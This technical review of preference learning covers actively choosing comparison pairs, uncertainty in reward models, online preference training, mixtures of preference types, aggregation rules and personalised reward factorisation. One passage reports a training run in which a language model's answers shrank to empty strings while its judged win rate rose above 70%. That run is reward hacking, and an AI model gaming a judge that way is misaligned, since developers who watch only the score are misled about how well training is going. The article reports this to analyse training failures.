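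Two answers can have nearly equal rewards without being nearly identical. A careful but long-winded explanation may have about the same reward as a brisk one with a small mistake. Because the two differ on several features, a person's choice between them reveals a good deal about how that person trades one quality against another. Two drafts that differ by a comma are also nearly tied, but a choice between them reveals almost nothing. The half-width in Zhao and Jun's rule accounts for this, because it is small when the features barely differ. Uncertainty sampling ignores the half-width, so it could use up the available judgements on nearly identical pairs.

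### Measuring the uncertainty of a neural network

All of these scores except plain uncertainty sampling need a measure of the reward model's uncertainty, but ordinary training produces only a single set of weights, with no such measure. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full matrix M would have 49 billion billion entries, so developers approximate it.

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be similar where the comparisons determine the reward and to differ elsewhere, so the spread of the predictions is a measure of uncertainty. Training five models takes about five times as much compute as training one. The heads in *ActiveUltraFeedback* avoid most of this extra compute because they share one frozen network. Dropout needs only one model. It switches off a random set of the network's units at each prediction, and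 the variation between predictions is used as the measure of uncertainty, though researchers dispute how well this works.

A last-layer approximation treats the earlier layers as fixed and estimates uncertainty only for the final layer's weights. The reward is then a weighted sum of known features, so the formulas for optimal design apply directly. With 4,096 features, M has about 17 million entries, which a computer can handle. However, the features may be wrong. If the network has no feature for sarcasm, the estimated uncertainty can be low for sarcastic answers that the model scores inaccurately.

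Zhou and Biyik developed a method that keeps some uncertainty about every layer. They first train the whole network on a small set of comparisons and record how the weights move. They then allow later changes only along the 200 directions in which the weights moved most. They represent the uncertainty as a normal distribution over 200 numbers, whose covariance matrix has 40,000 entries. Covering all the weights in a network of 5,000 would take 25 million. After each answer they update the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, which replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line near the current estimate and so gives the update an exact formula. Random directions also work if there are enough of them, and then the method needs no initial comparisons.

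The filter learns from only the newest answer, while the other methods compared went back over all the answers each time to avoid forgetting earlier ones. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five models and more than 40 times as fast as a method that repeatedly samples the last layer's weights. On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, it predicted new comparisons at least as well as the four alternatives. This held whether the questions were random or actively chosen, so part of the improvement came from the fitting method rather than the choice of questions.

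The practical benefit was smaller than these results suggest. When Zhou and Biyik trained simulated robots on the rewards from each method, all the robots performed about equally well, and either matched robots trained on the true reward or did slightly worse. Zhou and Biyik used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of a modern language model. In the main tests, a formula generated the labels. None of the methods fitted labels from a crowd of people well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences in taste within the crowd.

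### Why batches need variety

People take time to answer, so developers usually send out questions in batches. Choosing the 50 highest-scoring pairs is a poor way to fill a batch, because they may all score highly for the same reason.

The example of accuracy and length shows how little a repeated question adds. Comparing the short, correct answer with the long, mistaken one has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. Repeating the question adds only 0.21 bits, even if the person judges it afresh, because the first answer has already made one reward function more probable. Fifty repeats together cannot yield more than 1 bit, because that was the total uncertainty between the two functions. A second question about an unrelated preference, such as formal or casual tone, could add another 0.53 bits.

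A simple remedy is to fill the batch one pair at a time and update M after adding each pair. The update needs only the pair's features and the current estimate of p, so the developer can make it before anyone has replied. After the first question about accuracy, a second would raise the determinant by a smaller proportion, so a question about tone becomes the better choice.

Zhao and Jun built an artificial problem, with 15 weights and 100 pairs, that shows what happens when the questions lack variety. Sixty pairs have clear winners and differ in many ways. The other 40 are near-ties, in which the better option wins only 51% or 52% of the time, and apart from their small reward differences they all vary along the same line. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting the near-ties and gathered little other information, so its estimates were too imprecise to settle many of the easy pairs. It did much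 worse than every other method, including random choice. Zhao and Jun's design settled the most pairs at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. These are very large numbers of labels for 15 weights, and a developer with a few hundred would do better to skip such near-ties.

### A test on recorded human judgements

Zhao and Jun tested their practical rule on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which people had compared chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They took features from a frozen language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and trained only a linear head on top of them. Each method chose pairs in batches of 50 and received their recorded labels only after choosing them. They repeated the experiment 50 times, splitting the data into training and test sets differently each time.

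Zhao and Jun's rule had higher held-out accuracy than all five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early on but then improved little, which they attribute to its not using the answers. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up by the end. Early in training, the estimates it relies on are mostly noise, so a pair that looks like a near-tie may not be one. The half-width in Zhao and Jun's rule works like the D-optimal criterion while uncertainty is high, and the size of the difference matters more once the estimates are reliable.

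They then tested whether the reward models could pick good answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, each reward model chose one, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The measure was

100 × (score with their rule − score with the other method) / (score with the other method − score of a random answer)

For example, if a random answer scores 1.0, a reward model trained with another method picks answers that score 2.0, and one trained with their rule picks answers that score 2.1, the improvement is 10%, because the gain over a random answer rises from 1.0 to 1.1. On average, their rule beat all five other methods at three label budgets and with both judges. The margin was widest over selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first one whose winner is still in doubt. The margin over D-optimal design was narrower,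 and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

This is reasonable evidence that a good rule reduces the number of human labels needed when the features are fixed, but it leaves out some of what happens when people answer live. The dataset has one recorded label for each pair, so no method could ask about a close pair again. The original annotators also judged a natural mixture of easy and hard pairs, while a live system using this rule would show people mostly close pairs.

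### Random pairs in online training

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much less favourable conclusion. It studies online preference training, in which a language model writes pairs of answers, a judge picks the better one, and direct preference optimisation updates the model before it writes more. This method has no separate reward model. It treats an answer's reward as proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability after training and its probability before.

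Their active method first selects the prompts with the highest entropy, where the language model's answers are least predictable. From these it takes the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. They compared this with choosing random pairs on three tasks (harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions), using four language models with up to 7 billion parameters and six AI judges. They ran each combination three times with each method. The main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the model's answer after this training to its answer before. They also recorded the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

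Active selection had no consistent advantage over random pairs. Random pairs produced the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 reported combinations, including all six where the judge was one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. With GPT-5 itself as judge, Qwen2.5-7B reached a win rate of 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with active selection, so active selection did not improve it. The table shows some of the largest differences.

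| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change in points, random | Benchmark change in points, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, Skywork, Gemma-2B | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.6 | −9.4 |
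| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Beaver, DeBERTa and Skywork are reward models used as judges. A drop of nine or more points on the benchmarks means at least one run had collapsed. In one such run, with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to 4 over 300 training steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%, so a developer watching only the win rate would have thought training was going well.

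Oh and colleagues see the clearest benefit of active selection in the harmlessness results for Gemma-2B, where it prevented these collapses, but the evidence is thin. With Beaver, random selection lost 9.55 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.90, which is about what one collapsed run and two healthy ones would produce. On the instruction task with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost about as much with active selection as with random pairs. Llama-3.2-3B with the DeBERTa judge had a large drop only with active selection. Active selection may make training steadier in some fragile cases, but three runs per combination are too few to show when.

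Active selection was also slow. A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the language model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. This delay matters more with an AI judge, which answers immediately and for very little money, so needing fewer labels saves almost nothing. If people had spent a minute on each pair in a batch of 64, the labelling would have taken over an hour, and three more minutes of computing would have been worthwhile for a more useful batch.

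The results of Oh and colleagues and of Zhao and Jun conflict less than they appear to, because the two methods select nearly opposite pairs. In the table of four invented pairs, a rule that selects the largest predicted difference would choose pair 4, where the winner is clearest, while Zhao and Jun's rule would rank that pair last. Choosing large differences makes some sense in online training, since a clear contrast gives the language model a strong signal, and a judge's disagreement exposes a serious error. But when the prediction is right, the developer learns little from the label. The experiment is therefore a fair test of one popular method but provides little evidence on whether asking about unsettled pairs would help. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method and that larger models may behave differently.

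They suggest that random pairs do well because a language model's own answers are already varied and relevant to what it needs to learn. A developer can check whether this holds before building an elaborate selection rule. Even a perfect rule can save only a modest share of the labels if most of the available pairs are about equally informative, but the saving can be many times larger if most are near-duplicates or have obvious winners. In either case, a fair test compares the rule with random selection at the same number of labels and scores both on test pairs drawn at random. Actively chosen pairs are unsuitable for testing because they overrepresent the kinds of pairs the rule selects.

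### The person answering

The scores so far ignore how much time and effort each question takes to answer. A question with an expected gain of 0.5 bits that takes ten seconds is a better choice than one with 0.7 bits that takes a minute. The closest pairs tend to be the slowest to judge, and people's answers to them are also the least stable. A developer can divide each score by the expected answering time, or mix in some easier pairs to give people a rest.

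Some questions take a long time because the person has to try the options physically. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, consider robots that assist a wearer's movement. The paper allows about two minutes for each question. The wearer compares each new setting with the previous one, so every trial yields a comparison. The developer cannot freely choose which pair of outcomes the wearer compares, because nobody knows beforehand how a setting will affect this wearer's effort or comfort. Park and Collins therefore learn which outcomes each setting produces at the same time as they learn which outcomes the wearer prefers.

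One rule for choosing the next question looks one step ahead. For each candidate setting, it predicts the outcome and the wearer's answer, then updates both models as if those predictions had come true. It measures how much this would reduce uncertainty across a group of settings that are not yet clearly better or worse than the current one. Measuring the reduction only at the candidate would favour questions that reveal little beyond that setting's own result. In tests with 30 simulated users, this rule needed fewer questions to learn their preferences than rules based on information gain alone. This supports choosing questions that help settle uncertain comparisons, though real wearers may be less consistent than simulated ones.

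People also overlook things. A person showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but not notice how close the mug passes to someone's face. A standard method would infer that distance to people matters little, and would use its early questions to correct that mistake. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this in two ways.

The method first changes the prior that the robot takes from the demonstrations. It uses a technique from earlier work to detect which features the person handled consistently, and a language model to estimate which ones are irrelevant to the task. The new prior keeps what the robot learned about the consistent features, such as the distance to the laptop, and holds the weights of irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, close to zero. For features that the person neglected,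 it discards the evidence from the demonstrations and treats all weights as equally plausible. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so expected information gain selects questions about them without any change to its formula.

The robot also tells the person what it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on it. To interpret the answer, Merker and colleagues multiply each feature's contribution to the Bradley-Terry formula by a number representing how much attention the person pays to that feature. After an explanation, that number is zero for every feature the robot did not mention. If the robot mentioned only how close it passes to the person, comparing two paths that pass equally close has an expected information gain of zero, however much the paths differ in other ways.

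In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup, the new prior beat standard active learning by up to 30.8%, with the largest gains when the robot asked few questions. The simulated people attended to exactly the features that the robot named, so the simulations could not show whether real people would. In a user study, which gives better evidence on that point, the prior and the explanations each significantly improved how well the robot recovered people's rewards, and using both worked better than using either alone.

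Asking someone to consider only the distance to people changes what their answer means. If they ignore the instruction and pick a path because it avoids the laptop, the robot will wrongly attribute their choice to the distance to people. If they follow it, their answer shows which path they prefer on that distance alone. It gives no direct evidence of how far out of its way, or how much closer to the laptop, they would want the robot to go to keep the mug away from someone's face. To learn how they trade off distance to people against distance to the laptop, the robot would need at least a few comparisons in which both vary and the person weighs them together.

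## Grouping people into preference types

The last two sections mostly treated all the judgements as if one person had made them. Suppose instead that half of a population prefers long answers and the other half prefers short ones. Given one of each, the first group chooses the long answer 90% of the time, and the second group chooses it 10% of the time. Overall, the long answer wins half the comparisons, so a pooled Bradley-Terry model gives both answers the same reward. The model would do the same if everyone were indifferent to length, but here, giving everyone answers of the same length would disappoint the half who prefer the other.

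A preference type is a group of people whom the developer treats as sharing one reward function. In this example, the developer can detect the two types with two answers per person, but not with one.

| Result | Two equal types (90% and 10%) | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| One answer: A | 50% | 50% |
| Two answers: both A | 41% | 25% |
| Two answers: both B | 41% | 25% |
| Two answers: one of each | 18% | 50% |

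The 41% is the average of 0.9² and 0.1². The second question should use a new pair of answers that differ in length by the same amount, because people may remember what they chose the first time. Even a small test is informative. If 16 of 20 people give matching answers, the probability of at least that many matches in an indifferent population is about 0.6%. The developer needs to know which answers came from the same person.

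When the groups are unequal, a pooled model tends to follow the larger one. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found that direct preference optimisation struggled to learn the minority's preferences when the training data also contained the majority's. Pooling can also hide strong preferences. Suppose that 60% of people have a reward difference of 2 in favour of A, and 40% have a difference of 4 in favour of B. A wins 54% of the comparisons, so a pooled model ranks it first, but B has the higher average reward. This happens because the logistic curve flattens at large differences, so doubling the difference from 2 to 4 only raises the chance of choosing B from 88% to 98%. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same distortion, in which the standard method underweights strong preferences and overweights weak ones.

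*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single system for everyone should aim at the average reward across types, and shows that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal that average. The average may be the wrong target, because differences in reward may not reflect how much people care.

### The mixture model

Statisticians describe a population of types with a mixture model. Each of K types makes up a share q of the population and has its own reward function. Everyone belongs to one type, and people of the same type answer independently of one another and from one question to the next. The probability of one person's answers is

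q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + q_K L_K

where L₁ is the probability of all those answers under the reward function of type 1, and so on. Each L is a product of Bradley-Terry probabilities, one for each comparison. The idea comes from latent class analysis, which the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld introduced around 1950 to sort survey respondents by their patterns of answers.

If the developer knew everyone's type, fitting each type's rewards would be easy. If the developer knew the rewards, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each person's type. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin described in general form in 1977, alternates between these two calculations:

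1. Guess each type's share and reward function.
2. Calculate the probability that each person belongs to each type. For type 1 it is q₁L₁ divided by the sum above.
3. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities across people. Refit its reward function to everyone's answers, counting each person's answers in proportion to their probability of belonging to the type.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

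Suppose the two types in the opening example are equally common, and someone answers A, A, B. Type 1, which likes length, gives these answers with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Type 2 gives them with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The probability that this person belongs to type 1 is therefore

(0.5 × 0.081) / (0.5 × 0.081 + 0.5 × 0.009) = 0.9

In the refit, this person's answers get a weight of 0.9 for type 1 and 0.1 for type 2.

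The algorithm can find types from a poor starting guess. Suppose six people each answer three such questions. Two choose A every time, two choose B every time, one answers A, A, B, and one answers A, B, B. The developer starts by guessing that type 1 chooses A 60% of the time and type 2 does so 40% of the time. Under that guess, each person who always chose A has a 77% probability of belonging to type 1, and refitting raises type 1's rate of choosing A to 69%. Further rounds raise it to 80%, 86% and then 87%, where it settles, while type 2's rate settles at 13%.

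Each round makes the observed answers at least as probable as before, but the algorithm can stop at a poor solution. If the starting guess gives both types the same reward function, the algorithm assigns every person a 50% probability of belonging to each type, and the two reward functions stay identical. Developers therefore run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the best result.

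*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses EM to train a separate language model for each type. When training the model for a type, it weights each annotator's comparisons by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type. Like direct preference optimisation, the method needs no reward model.

### Fitting each person first or fitting together

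A simpler method fits a reward model to each person separately and then groups people with similar weights. A common way to group them is k-means, which assigns each person to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its members' weights, and repeats.

This works poorly when people have answered few questions, or different ones. Two people might both give length and accuracy a weight of 1, but one has compared only answers that differ in length, and the other only answers that differ in accuracy. With a prior centred on zero, the separate fits give the first person no weight for accuracy and the second no weight for length, so the two people appear to have different tastes. When the developer fits types and rewards together, a single type with both weights at 1 explains both people's answers. Other members of the type must have made enough comparisons to determine those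 weights.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on four simulated robots. Its method, PREC, first trains a network to predict how a robot's state changes after an action, which needs no human labels. It then freezes this network and uses a variant of EM to train a scoring component for each group. Each round assigns every user to their most probable group, but still counts their labels in the other groups with a weight of 0.05. This keeps a group with only one or two members from overfitting to their labels.

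Thirty simulated users each labelled 50 short clips as good or bad, based on their own weights for three qualities, including stability and energy efficiency. PREC models each label by applying the logistic function to the clip's score, rather than to the difference between two scores as in a model of comparisons. Kim and colleagues evaluated the groupings with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when users' true weights are closer to those of their own group than to those of the nearest other group.

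| Number of groups | Fitted together (PREC) | Fitted separately, then k-means | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | −0.22 |

The separate fits had an advantage because they used the three true qualities as features, while PREC worked from the robots' states and actions. The methods were nearly equal with two groups. Neighbouring groups are more alike when there are five, so errors in the separate fits probably put more users in the wrong group.

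Kim and colleagues then trained a controller for each group and scored it by each user's own preferences. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, group controllers scored higher on average than a single shared controller or individual ones when users gave 10 to 50 labels each. At 500 labels, individual controllers had the highest average. The shared controller was best or nearly best for the worst-off 30% of users when labels were few, but its score for them fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels. The general pattern is expected, because sharing data reduces noise but matters less once each person has given many labels. The number of labels at which individual models overtake group models will differ for real people, whose tastes depend on more than three qualities.

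Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, fit each person separately but take the errors into account. They estimate each person's weights and a radius that should contain the true weights. The radius depends on the direction that the person's comparisons cover least. In its simplest form, their method links two people if

distance between their estimated weights < threshold − sum of their radii

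The method links two people if the distance between them is less than the threshold minus the sum of their radii. With a threshold of 1 and a distance of 0.3, it links people whose radii are 0.2 and 0.4, because 0.3 is less than 1 − 0.6, but not people whose radii are both 0.4. It then refits each person's reward using their comparisons and those of everyone linked to them. The developer sets the threshold instead of the number of types. A higher threshold brings in more data, but also more people with different tastes.

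They tested the method on 40 simulated users in eight clusters, with 1,000 comparisons each, and on 42 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They drew 1,000 comparisons from each annotator, all of whom had made more than that. They measured how much less reward the method's choices gave than the best available choices.

| Alternative method | Reported improvement, simulated users | Reported improvement, Reddit annotators |
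|---|---|---|
| k-means | 88.1% | 61.5% |
| One pooled model | 95.1% | 82.8% |
| A separate model for each person | 3.4% | 86.2% |

The k-means result for simulated users is less impressive than it looks, because Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues set the number of clusters to the square root of the number of users, which is about six and too few to recover eight clusters. For the Reddit annotators, nobody knows the best choices, so the researchers estimated them from the same dataset. The Reddit result therefore shows how quickly the method approaches a fit to all the data, but is weaker evidence of how well it predicts what annotators want.

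The experiments used at least 100 comparisons per person, which is more than most users of an assistant would make. Someone with only a handful of comparisons has a large radius and gets few links or none, so the method helps these people least, even though they would gain the most from pooling. A second version of the method addresses this by asking the person more questions, each about the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. Starting with 20% of the data, 500 rounds of these questions reduced the shortfall by 57.5% more than random questions did for the Reddit annotators, and by 18.0% more for the simulated users.

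### What comparisons can identify

A model is identifiable if only one set of parameters would fit unlimited data. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the distribution of preferences is not identifiable when each person makes a single two-way comparison. If half the population has any set of weights and the other half has the same weights with opposite signs, then for every pair, one half chooses A exactly as often as the other half rejects it, so A wins 50% of the time. The data look the same whether tastes are strong, weak or absent, however many people answer.

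Two answers per person are enough to reject indifference in the opening example, but estimating the types takes more. If each person answers the same kind of question m times, the developer learns what share chose A no times, once, and so on up to m times. These m + 1 shares add up to 1, so only m of them are independent. A model with K types has 2K − 1 unknowns, made up of K choice probabilities and K − 1 independent population shares. Two types therefore need at least three answers per person, and three types need at least five. Questions about several traits can provide more information.

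With too few answers, different sets of types can fit equally well. For instance, a population in which 32% always choose A, 32% always choose B and 36% are indifferent can fit as well as the two types from the opening example.

| Result | Two types | Three types |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers: both A | 41% | 41% |
| Three answers: all A | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Four answers: two of each | 4.9% | 13.5% |

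Two or three answers per person cannot tell these populations apart, but four can, given enough people.

Another remedy is to ask each person to choose the best of three options. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a theorem from econometrics showing that one such choice per person can identify the distribution of preferences, given enough people and enough variety in the options. Suppose the options are a short, a medium and a long answer, and half the people prefer longer answers. For them, each step up in length multiplies the odds of an answer being chosen by nine, so under the Plackett-Luce model they choose the long answer 89% of the time, the medium one 10% and the short one 1%. The other half prefer shorter answers, and their percentages are reversed. Across both groups, the short and long answers are each chosen 45% of the time and the medium one 10%, whereas an indifferent population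 would choose each a third of the time.

The theorem assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features. Without that assumption, a single type that dislikes medium answers could produce the same 45-10-45 split. A developer could distinguish this single type from two opposed types by having some people compare only the medium and long answers. The single type would choose the long answer 82% of the time, while the two opposed types together would choose it 50%.

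According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, even minimal information about the annotators can bring a substantial improvement, and full feedback from every type of annotator is enough to learn the best single policy.

### Choosing the number of types

Adding a type never worsens the best fit to the data used in fitting, so a developer who chose the number of types by that fit alone would end up with a type for almost every person. The Bayesian information criterion is a common correction. For each parameter in the model, it subtracts half the logarithm of the sample size from the log-probability of the data.

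For the six people who gave three answers each, a model with two types makes the answers about ten times as probable as a model with a single indifferent population, a gain of 2.3 in log-probability. The two-type model is penalised for having two more parameters. If the sample size is six people, the penalty is 1.8, so the two-type model scores slightly higher. If the developer counts the 18 answers as the sample instead, the penalty is 2.9 and the one-type model scores higher. Because the result depends on this choice, it is weak evidence for two types.

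A more direct check is to hide some of each person's answers, fit models with different numbers of types to the rest, and see which model best predicts the hidden answers. This also tests whether the types help with prediction, which is usually why the developer wants them.

More types also leave fewer comparisons for each. If 40 people make 50 comparisons each, one pooled model has 2,000 comparisons, but each of eight equal-sized types has only 250, so the standard errors are about 2.8 times as large.

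Practical limits may determine the number of types. Kim and colleagues let the developer fix it in advance because every additional controller needs checking. Makers of medical exoskeletons in the United States, for example, must provide software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Chidambaram and colleagues treat the number as a setting to tune.

### Types that are not real

Clustering methods will find groups where none exist. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B and answers three questions at random. A developer who splits people by majority answer gets one group that chose A 75% of the time and another that chose it 25%. On a fourth question, both groups would choose A half the time. The apparent types come entirely from using the same answers to form the groups and to describe them.

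Forcing people to choose can also make indifference look like a preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in two-way comparisons comes from lasting differences between people, from the lack of options such as "no preference", or from both. In the three-type population above, the 36% who are indifferent would be easy to identify if the developer let people report a tie. If they must choose, some may adopt a habit, such as always picking the answer on the left. If the longer answer usually appears on the left, that habit could then be fitted as a preference for longer answers.

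The wording of a question can also divide people who want the same thing. If half the annotators take "better" to mean more accurate and half take it to mean more pleasant to read, their answers will form two stable types. Collecting more answers will not remove these types, but a clearer question might. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts the instructions and the set of answers shown as part of "ballot design", which a developer should examine before interpreting a split.

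People who agree on every ranking can still look different if some are more consistent or use a rating scale differently. *Latent Preference Bandits* (Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson, 2025) defines a type only by the order in which it ranks the options. Two patients with the same subtype of a disease, for example, can belong to the same type if they prefer the same treatments but rate their pain differently. In the paper's experiments, this approach worked about as well as a method given each type's full distribution of ratings when people shared a scale, and better when they did not. Asking people to compare options avoids the problem of rating scales, but people can still differ in consistency. Someone with weights of 3 and 3 ranks every pair of answers in the same order as someone with weights of 1 and 1 but chooses more consistently, so a mixture model may put them in different types.

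Some of Kim and colleagues' simulated populations had no natural divisions because their weights were spread at random. Grouping similar users in such a population can still be useful because it lets them share data. But slightly different boundaries would give groups that are about as good, so a developer should not present the groups as distinct kinds of people. Continuous profiles, covered in the next section, avoid boundaries.

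### One model for each type, or one for everyone

The most direct way to use types is to build a separate system for each type and assign each person to their most probable type. When the assignment is uncertain, the developer can instead average the types' predictions, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to each type. The person who answered A, A, B has a 90% probability of belonging to type 1, so the chance that their next answer is A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, slightly lower than the 90% for someone known to belong to type 1.

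If everyone has to share one system, the developer needs a rule for weighing the types against each other. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits several reward models and trains the system to maximise the lowest reward any type receives. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret. A type's regret is the reward it would get from its own best system minus the reward it gets from the shared one. The two rules can lead to different choices, as in this example with two possible systems, each the best available for one type.

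| System | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The max-min rule selects Y and the regret rule selects X, but the absolute level of each type's rewards is arbitrary. If the developer adds 10 to both of type 2's rewards, the lowest rewards become 4 and 1.5, and the max-min rule switches to X. The regrets do not change, because they depend only on differences within each type's rewards. A developer who uses the max-min rule therefore needs some other reason for putting the types' rewards on a common scale.

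To train a single system, Chidambaram and colleagues start with equal weights for all types. After each short round of training, they measure every type's regret and raise the weights of the types with the most regret, so that their members' comparisons count for more in the next round. This protects small groups whose preferences would be lost in a pooled model, but it also makes the system sensitive to errors in those groups' estimated rewards. If a type has few members and they agree on every comparison, as when one response wins three comparisons out of three, the estimated reward differences can be very large. The type's estimated regret will then be large too, and a handful of answers could determine how the system behaves for everyone.

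Even with an accurate reward model for every type, a system may serve some types poorly. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, point out that some reward functions are much harder to train on than others. They trained controllers for some simulated users by starting from controllers already trained for others, and average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best alternative. Much of the improvement went to users whom ordinary training had served poorly. So when one type does badly, the developer should check whether training has failed before collecting more judgements from its members.

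## Fitting a reward model to a new person

A new person whose tastes lie between two preference types may get a reward function that suits them poorly. Reward factorisation removes the boundaries by treating each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few base rewards that everyone shares:

reward of an answer = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w_J b_J

Here b₁ to b_J are the answer's scores on J base rewards, and w₁ to w_J are the person's weights. The developer learns the base rewards from many people's comparisons, and then needs a new person's judgements only to estimate the weights, which serve as that person's preference profile.

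Suppose there are two base rewards, detail and warmth. Answer A scores 2 on detail and 0 on warmth, and answer B scores 0.5 on detail and 1 on warmth.

| Weights on detail and warmth | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 33% |

Recommender systems predict people's ratings of films in much the same way. The method needs few comparisons because it estimates few weights. If the error depends on the ratio of weights to comparisons, fitting six weights to 15 comparisons is about as precise as fitting 4,096 weights to 10,000.

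### Learning the base rewards

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version PReF. Its training data are comparisons that record who made each one, with many people judging the same pairs. Training has three steps:

1. Put the choices in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table when combined in different proportions. This gives rough starting values for the base rewards and for everyone's weights.
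3. Train a neural network to produce the base rewards for any prompt and answer. Adjust the network and the weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, with a penalty on large weights.

The rough start matters because the reward is the product of two unknowns, and fitting both at once can end in any of many poor solutions. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random values instead, results varied much more from run to run.

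The penalty on large weights also helps with the problem that different base rewards and weights can give the same predictions. Doubling every base reward and halving everyone's weights changes no predictions, and neither do many ways of blending the base rewards with one another. We therefore cannot tell from the comparisons that one base reward "is" warmth. GPT-4 gave PReF's main patterns useful labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", but another set of base rewards could fit equally well.

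*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but builds on the frozen features of an existing reward model. It learns a matrix that converts 4,096 features into a handful of base rewards, and fits each person's weights at the same time. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

Both methods fit a new person by freezing the base rewards and estimating only that person's weights. This is ordinary logistic regression with a few unknowns, and it avoids the instability of the training stage. PReF again penalises large weights.

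PReF also chooses which questions to ask. After each answer from the person, it finds the most uncertain combination of base rewards, then steers a language model to write one response that scores high on that combination and one that scores low. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

### A floor on the number of questions

Suppose there are eight equally likely profiles, one for each combination of three either-or tastes: long or short, formal or casual, blunt or gentle. Identifying a person's profile takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. If each answer reflects the person's taste with probability p, it supplies at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H is the entropy formula used earlier to score questions.

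| Reliability of each answer | Most information per answer (bits) | Fewest answers for 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 104 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 16 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 6 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 3 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, 75% reliability corresponds to a reward difference of 1.1 and 90% to a difference of 2.2. The minimum number of questions assumes that each one splits the remaining profiles evenly, and a simple questionnaire needs many more. With five questions on each of the three tastes and 75% reliability, the majority answer is right 90% of the time for any one taste, but all three are right only 72% of the time. Getting all three right about 95% of the time takes 15 questions on each, or 45 in total.

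Some of the papers' question counts are above this floor and others are below it. Shenfeld and colleagues say 10 to 20 questions are needed, and they used 15 in their test with real people. At 75% reliability, 15 answers carry at most 2.8 bits, enough to distinguish about seven profiles. Bose and colleagues fitted reward models to new people from PRISM using, on average, fewer than four comparisons each. At the same reliability, four comparisons carry at most 0.75 bits, which is not enough to distinguish two equally likely profiles. Partial information can still improve a model, but a large improvement from so few answers needs explaining.

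Simulated people can give far more information per comparison. PersonalLLM, a popular benchmark, uses a fixed formula to score eight answers for each simulated person, then pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The choice between them involves no error. The pair also shows which of the eight answers the person ranked first and last, which could carry up to 5.8 bits.

### Weights with uncertainty

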